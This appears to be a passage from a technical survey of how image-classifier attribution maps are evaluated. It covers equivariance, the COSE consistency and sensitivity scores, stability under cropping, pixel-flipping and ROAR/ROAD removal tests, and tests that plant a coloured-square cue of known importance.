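The muzzle's lead over the lawn goes from $+2.5$ to $-2.5$ if the classifier's evidence changed, and stays at $+2.5$ if only the map changed. If the classifier reacts equally strongly to the filling in both pictures, that reaction cancels out of the comparison. Step 4 covers the case where the muzzle and the lawn are substitutes, so that hiding either one has little effect but hiding both has a large one. A map that marks only one of them is then incomplete. Averaging maps over copies is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it would conceal a real change of evidence.

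### Networks that cannot change their evidence

If a network is exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts, we can rule out a change of evidence without hiding anything. Shifting the photograph and then hiding the muzzle produces the same picture as hiding the muzzle first and then shifting. The network therefore gives the photograph with its muzzle hidden the same score before and after the shift. It also gives the full photograph the same score before and after, so hiding the muzzle lowers the score equally in both positions. If the map doesn't move with the picture, the explanation method must be the cause.

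Crabbé and van der Schaar built their tests around such networks. For a group $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations, they score a method $e$ on an image $x$ by

$$\mathrm{Equiv}_{\mathcal{G}}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \cos\big(e(\rho_g x),\; \rho_g\, e(x)\big),$$

where the cosine is that of the angle between the two maps, treated as lists of numbers. A score of 1 means that the map moves exactly with the picture. For explanations that should not move, such as a list of the most influential training examples, they compare $e(\rho_g x)$ with $e(x)$ itself.

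The cosine needs a baseline, because maps of magnitudes can score high even when they are unrelated. Two maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, since every value is positive, but a correlation of about 0.

They prove that common gradient and masking methods are equivariant for an invariant network if the transformation only rearranges pixels and leaves any reference image the method uses unchanged. A uniformly black image meets the second condition, but random images do not. In their experiment with small pictures of clothing, the network gave a T-shirt and its shifted copy exactly the same probability, but Gradient SHAP, which uses random reference images, gave clearly different maps for the two.

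When Crabbé and van der Schaar relaxed a network's invariance, its explanations lost their equivariance. They replaced the network's final averaging over positions with a layer that keeps every position separate, and trained it on shifted pictures. Its predictions were almost invariant, but its attribution maps no longer moved reliably with the picture. In another network, designed to be nearly invariant to rotations and reflections, the predictions stayed nearly invariant throughout training while the equivariance of the gradients collapsed. They therefore warn against assuming that a method that passes the test on an invariant network will also be stable on an approximately invariant one, which is the usual kind in practice.

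### Consistency and sensitivity

*COSE* handles ordinary networks by sorting the copies according to the prediction. Its *consistency* score uses only the copies that keep their predicted label. Write $A(f, x)$ for the map of the model $f$ on the image $x$, $h$ for a colour change or blur, and $g$ for a movement. Then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{(x,h)} \mathrm{SSIM}\big(A(f,x),\, A(f,h(x))\big) + \sum_{(x,g)} \mathrm{SSIM}\big(A(f,x),\, g^{-1}A(f,g(x))\big)\right],$$

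where $N$ is the number of pairs that keep their label. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the means, variances and covariance of two pictures, and is 1 for identical ones.

A second score, *sensitivity*, averages $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ over the cases where the prediction changed. Some of these cases are augmented copies, and others come from running an earlier, partly trained version of the network on the same picture. The final score is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity. For example, a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 combine to 0.64. The disc that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its final score is 0. A method that returns a new random map each time has high sensitivity but fails because its consistency is low.

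The experiment covered seven explanation methods, five sets of images, and four network designs with two kinds of pretraining each. Grad-CAM had the highest combined score in 65% of the settings and the highest average, 64.7%. BlurIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, averaged 63.2%, and SmoothGrad averaged 57.9%. Explanations of transformers scored higher on average than those of convolutional networks. Grad-CAM did badly on some fine distinctions, possibly because its maps cover large areas. For example, it scored only 44.0% on a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species.

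Sorting by label is a crude way to decide whether a map should change. If darkening the image lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.92 to 0.55, the label stays the same, so consistency penalises a map that correctly shows the muzzle losing influence. When the label does change, sensitivity rewards any change in the map, even one unrelated to the new prediction. A method that drew a disc for every picture labelled "dog" and a ring for every picture labelled "wolf" would do well on both scores without locating any evidence.

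### Zooming in on the picture

Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, measured stability with a random crop $t$ that they enlarged to full size. They computed

$$\text{stability} = \mathrm{corr}\big(t(A(x)),\; A(t(x))\big),$$

where $A$ always explains the top label of the original picture. The formula crops the original map in the same way as the picture and compares it with the map of the cropped picture. They also measured the share of each map's total that falls on objects of the explained class, which they call the Weighting Game. Unlike the pointing game, it depends on the whole map and not only on its highest pixel.

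| Method | Stability, ResNet-50 | Share on object, ResNet-50 | Stability, ViT-B/32 | Share on object, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.878 | 30.5% | 0.669 | 26.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.908 | 20.4% | 0.634 | 27.7% |
| Layer-CAM | 0.908 | 20.3% | 0.505 | 30.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.878 | 30.5% | 0.024 | 16.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 0.473 | 24.5% | 0.132 | 16.5% |

Raatikainen and Rahtu conclude that a map must be stable enough to be accurate, but that more stability doesn't always make it more accurate. The results for ViT-B/32, a transformer, support the first claim. On ResNet-50, however, Guided Backprop was by far the least stable method but still placed more of its map on the object than the two most stable methods did. The Weighting Game, like other localisation tests, doesn't measure faithfulness.

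Guided Backprop is unstable here, though it was one of the most stable methods in the tests by Tětková and Hansen. The choice of correlation may explain much of the difference. Raatikainen and Rahtu correlate the ranks of the pixels, while Tětková and Hansen correlate the values. For example, two maps of 100 pixels might have values close to 1 at the same ten pixels and values below 0.001, in unrelated orders, at the other 90. The correlation would be nearly 1 for the values but only about 0.27 for the ranks, because ranking gives the order of the 90 negligible pixels as much weight as the rest. Reports of stability should therefore name the measure, and computing both is worthwhile.

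### Training a network to have stable maps

Since instability depends on the network as well as the explanation method, one can try to train it away. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w^T x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function. Its gradient is $H'(w^T x)\,w$. Between two inputs, $H'$ changes by at most the largest value of $|H''|$ times the change in $w^T x$, and so

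$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \;\le\; \max|H''|\;\lVert w \rVert^2\;\lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

The gradient map is stable if the function has low curvature, which bounds how much the gradient can change over a given pixel distance. This bound is more useful for faint noise than for augmented copies, because even a one-pixel shift can produce an image far from the original in pixel distance.

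They compared an ordinary network with two others. One used adversarial training, which trains on images with small changes chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. The other added a layer that blurs the network's early activation maps. On noisy copies that kept their label, adversarial training made the maps more similar to the originals, and the blur helped further. A second measure, *relative output stability*, takes the relative change in the map, divides it by the change in the class scores, and keeps the largest value among nearby inputs with the same label. Lower values are better. The table gives this measure for plain gradients, together with each network's accuracy:

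| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

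On this measure, the blur partly offsets the harm from adversarial training, but the ordinary network still does best on all three sets of images. The measure may exaggerate the harm because it divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. If the map changes by 2 and the scores change by 1, the ratio is 2. If training reduces these changes to 1 and 0.4, the ratio rises to 2.5, even though the map is steadier.

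The accuracies matter more for anyone who wants to explain an existing classifier, because a steadier map of the retrained network explains that network, not the original, and the retrained network is wrong about a third of the time on ImageNette. People may not notice the loss of accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues showed maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary network and 3.14 for the one with the blur, although the latter was about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

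### Testing a map by removing pixels

Pixel flipping, which *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) also uses, ranks the pixels by attributed relevance and replaces them in that order with zeros or random values. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) adds a second run in the reverse order. If the map is good, the class score should fall quickly when the most relevant regions are removed first and stay high for a long time when the least relevant ones are removed first, which leaves a large area between the two score curves.

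How much of the image is removed can decide which map scores better. In the three-region photograph from the comparison of masking methods, suppose one map ranks the dog's head first, its body second and the lawn third, while another ranks the lawn first, then the head and the body. The probability starts at 0.9. Removing regions in the first map's order gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second map's order gives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. After one step the lawn-first map looks better because its probability is lower, but over the whole curve the head-first map does better, with an area of 0.57 against 0.63. Tětková and Hansen stopped at 20% of the pixels, so their score favours maps that find evidence no other region can replace.

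A more serious weakness is that the damaged pictures are unlike anything the network trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on similarly damaged pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for classification therefore remained, and the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

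This gives masking methods an advantage in deletion, insertion and pixel-flipping tests. Suppose a classifier ignores the sky in ordinary photographs, but painting the sky black lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6. Occlusion with black patches will mark the sky as important. A deletion test with black pixels will appear to confirm this, because it also lowers the probability by blackening the sky. A map that correctly leaves the sky unmarked will get a worse score. The deletion and insertion scores for OSA-DAS and plain occlusion are open to the same objection. At the least, the test should fill the deleted pixels differently from the method that produced the map.

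### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove this advantage by training again, in a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute the attribution map of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

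One study tested 18 kinds of map on three sets of photographs, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each combination. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. Neither did SmoothGrad, averaged over 15 noisy copies, and it was often worse than a single map. VarGrad and the version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did far better.

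ROAR answers a different question from pixel flipping. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, it measures a series of new models, and so says more about which features matter in the data than about the model we wanted to explain. A small example makes the difference plain. Let $z$ and $\eta$ be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the label depend on whether $z$ is positive. The model receives two features:

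$$x_1 = \frac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

$x_2$ alone carries no information about the label, but the best model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise, and is always right. Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers this model's accuracy to about 53%, because the model relies on $x_2$ to cancel the noise.

Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features that share a noise term, only four of which carry information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which placed the other 12 features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as they removed those 12, which they take as evidence that tests without retraining are misleading. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12. But a linear model fitted to such data will generally use the 12 features to cancel the noise, so accuracy may have dropped quickly partly because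 the original model relied on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore correctly shows that the label can be predicted without the other 12, but it doesn't show whether the original model used them.

### What the shape of the hole reveals

The retrained network can also learn from the position of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this leak using mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the picture after removal and filling. Then

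$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape and position of the hole. The third cancels the second only if the hole is hard to recognise in the filled picture.

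Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map marks exactly the object's pixels for removal. The remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0. But the hole's position reveals the class, so the second term is one bit. If the hole is filled with a colour that occurs nowhere else, the network can detect it and the third term is 0. The retrained network is then always right, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

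The correction by Rong and colleagues, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the hole harder to detect. They report that with this filling they could test the original classifier instead of a retrained one, which changed the results little and saved up to 99% of the computation. Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD on their networks and found that adversarial training with the blur raised the score of plain gradients on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19, but lowered that of Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST from 0.32 to 0.28.

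The form of the map affects the results of both tests. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) chose which pixels to remove from photographs of birds at random, without using a model. A retrained network was 71.0% accurate when half of each picture was removed as scattered pixels, but only 28.2% accurate when half was removed as a single random rectangle. Scattered removal leaves enough neighbouring pixels to infer what is missing, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

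When pixels are removed according to a blurred map, they form compact areas, so blurring should improve the map's score. Song and colleagues tested this with nine kinds of map, three sets of images and three removal rates, for a total of 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. But the blur uses neither the image nor the classifier, so it cannot add information about the classifier to the map. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing improved its own method's score.

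Song and colleagues also prove that a map can score better on ROAR after losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and its label equals the first. A map marks the first pixel for one model and the second for another, and we test it on both equally often. Once the marked pixel is removed, a retrained classifier can be right 75% of the time. If the map instead always marks the first pixel, it no longer depends on the model, but accuracy falls to 50%, which ROAR counts as an improvement.

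This bias may explain part of VarGrad's success. Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. The bias also affects maps averaged over augmented copies, because alignment and averaging blur them. A fair comparison would blur a single map until it is as smooth as the averaged map, and credit the augmented copies only with improvement over the blurred map.

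### New copies as a test set

Augmented copies can test an explanation without holes. If we fitted a surrogate model $g$ to the classifier's output $f$ on one set of copies, we can draw a new set from the same distribution and compute

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output on the new copies. A perfect surrogate has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that does no better than a constant has 0 or less. The comparison with a constant is necessary because the error alone can mislead. If the probability of "dog" varies across the copies with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the surrogate is typically off by 0.1, then $R^2 = 0.75$. If the probability varies by only 0.02 and the surrogate is off by 0.015, the error is much smaller but $R^2$ is only 0.44.

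A high $R^2$ confirms only that the surrogate captures the effect of whatever varied among the copies. The four surrogates that split the score differently between the dog and the grass would all have an $R^2$ of 1 on new copies made by changing the brightness.

To test an attribution map, we can make it from one set of copies and hide its highest-ranked region in another set, moving the mask to follow that region in each copy. If the region is a dog's muzzle, and hiding it lowers the "dog" score much more than hiding other regions of the same size and shape, the map also holds for copies that weren't used to make it. The filling again affects the score, but the comparison regions have the same filling, and using equal shapes removes the advantage of a blurred map.

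### Planting a cue whose importance is known

All these tests lack a correct answer to compare with. One way to provide one is to build it into the training data. *COSE* describes a test in which Zhou and colleagues randomise image labels so that they agree only with one alteration of the picture, so the network must rely on that alteration. Another test uses the BAM dataset, made by pasting objects from one set of pictures into another, and trains models so that the importance of each part is known.

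We could randomly label pictures of dogs and cats as "dog" or "cat", put a red 16 × 16 pixel square in every picture labelled "dog" and a blue one in every picture labelled "cat", and train a network on them. Both labels need a square, because otherwise the evidence for one of them would be the absence of a square, which a map can't highlight at any pixel. We should first check that the network learned the cue by changing the square's colour in new pictures and seeing whether the prediction changes. The square covers 0.5% of a 224-pixel picture, so a map that spreads its attribution at random puts about 0.5% of it on the square, while a correct map puts most of it there.

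The same network can be used to test a probability curve. Changing the hue of the whole image recolours the square, so a large enough change should alter the prediction. If the square's position was random in training, small shifts of the image that keep the square in the frame should have little effect. A flat curve under hue changes would suggest a mistake in the analysis or too narrow a range of hues.

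Planted cues can also test the stability measures themselves. Each picture gets one square on the left and another on the right, each red or blue at random. The left square's colour determines the label in bright pictures, and the right square's colour determines it in dark ones. If a bright picture with two red squares is darkened, a network that has learned the rule makes the same prediction but now relies on the right square, which we can confirm by recolouring one square at a time. A faithful map therefore has to move from the left square to the right, but the consistency formula would score it lower than a map that stayed on the left.

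*COSE* objects that such tests do not capture how networks behave on natural images. A method that finds a lone coloured square may still fail on a dog, where the evidence is spread over fur, ears and muzzle and much of it is redundant. The tests can still expose a poor method, because finding a square that the network is known to depend on is much easier than finding the evidence for a dog.
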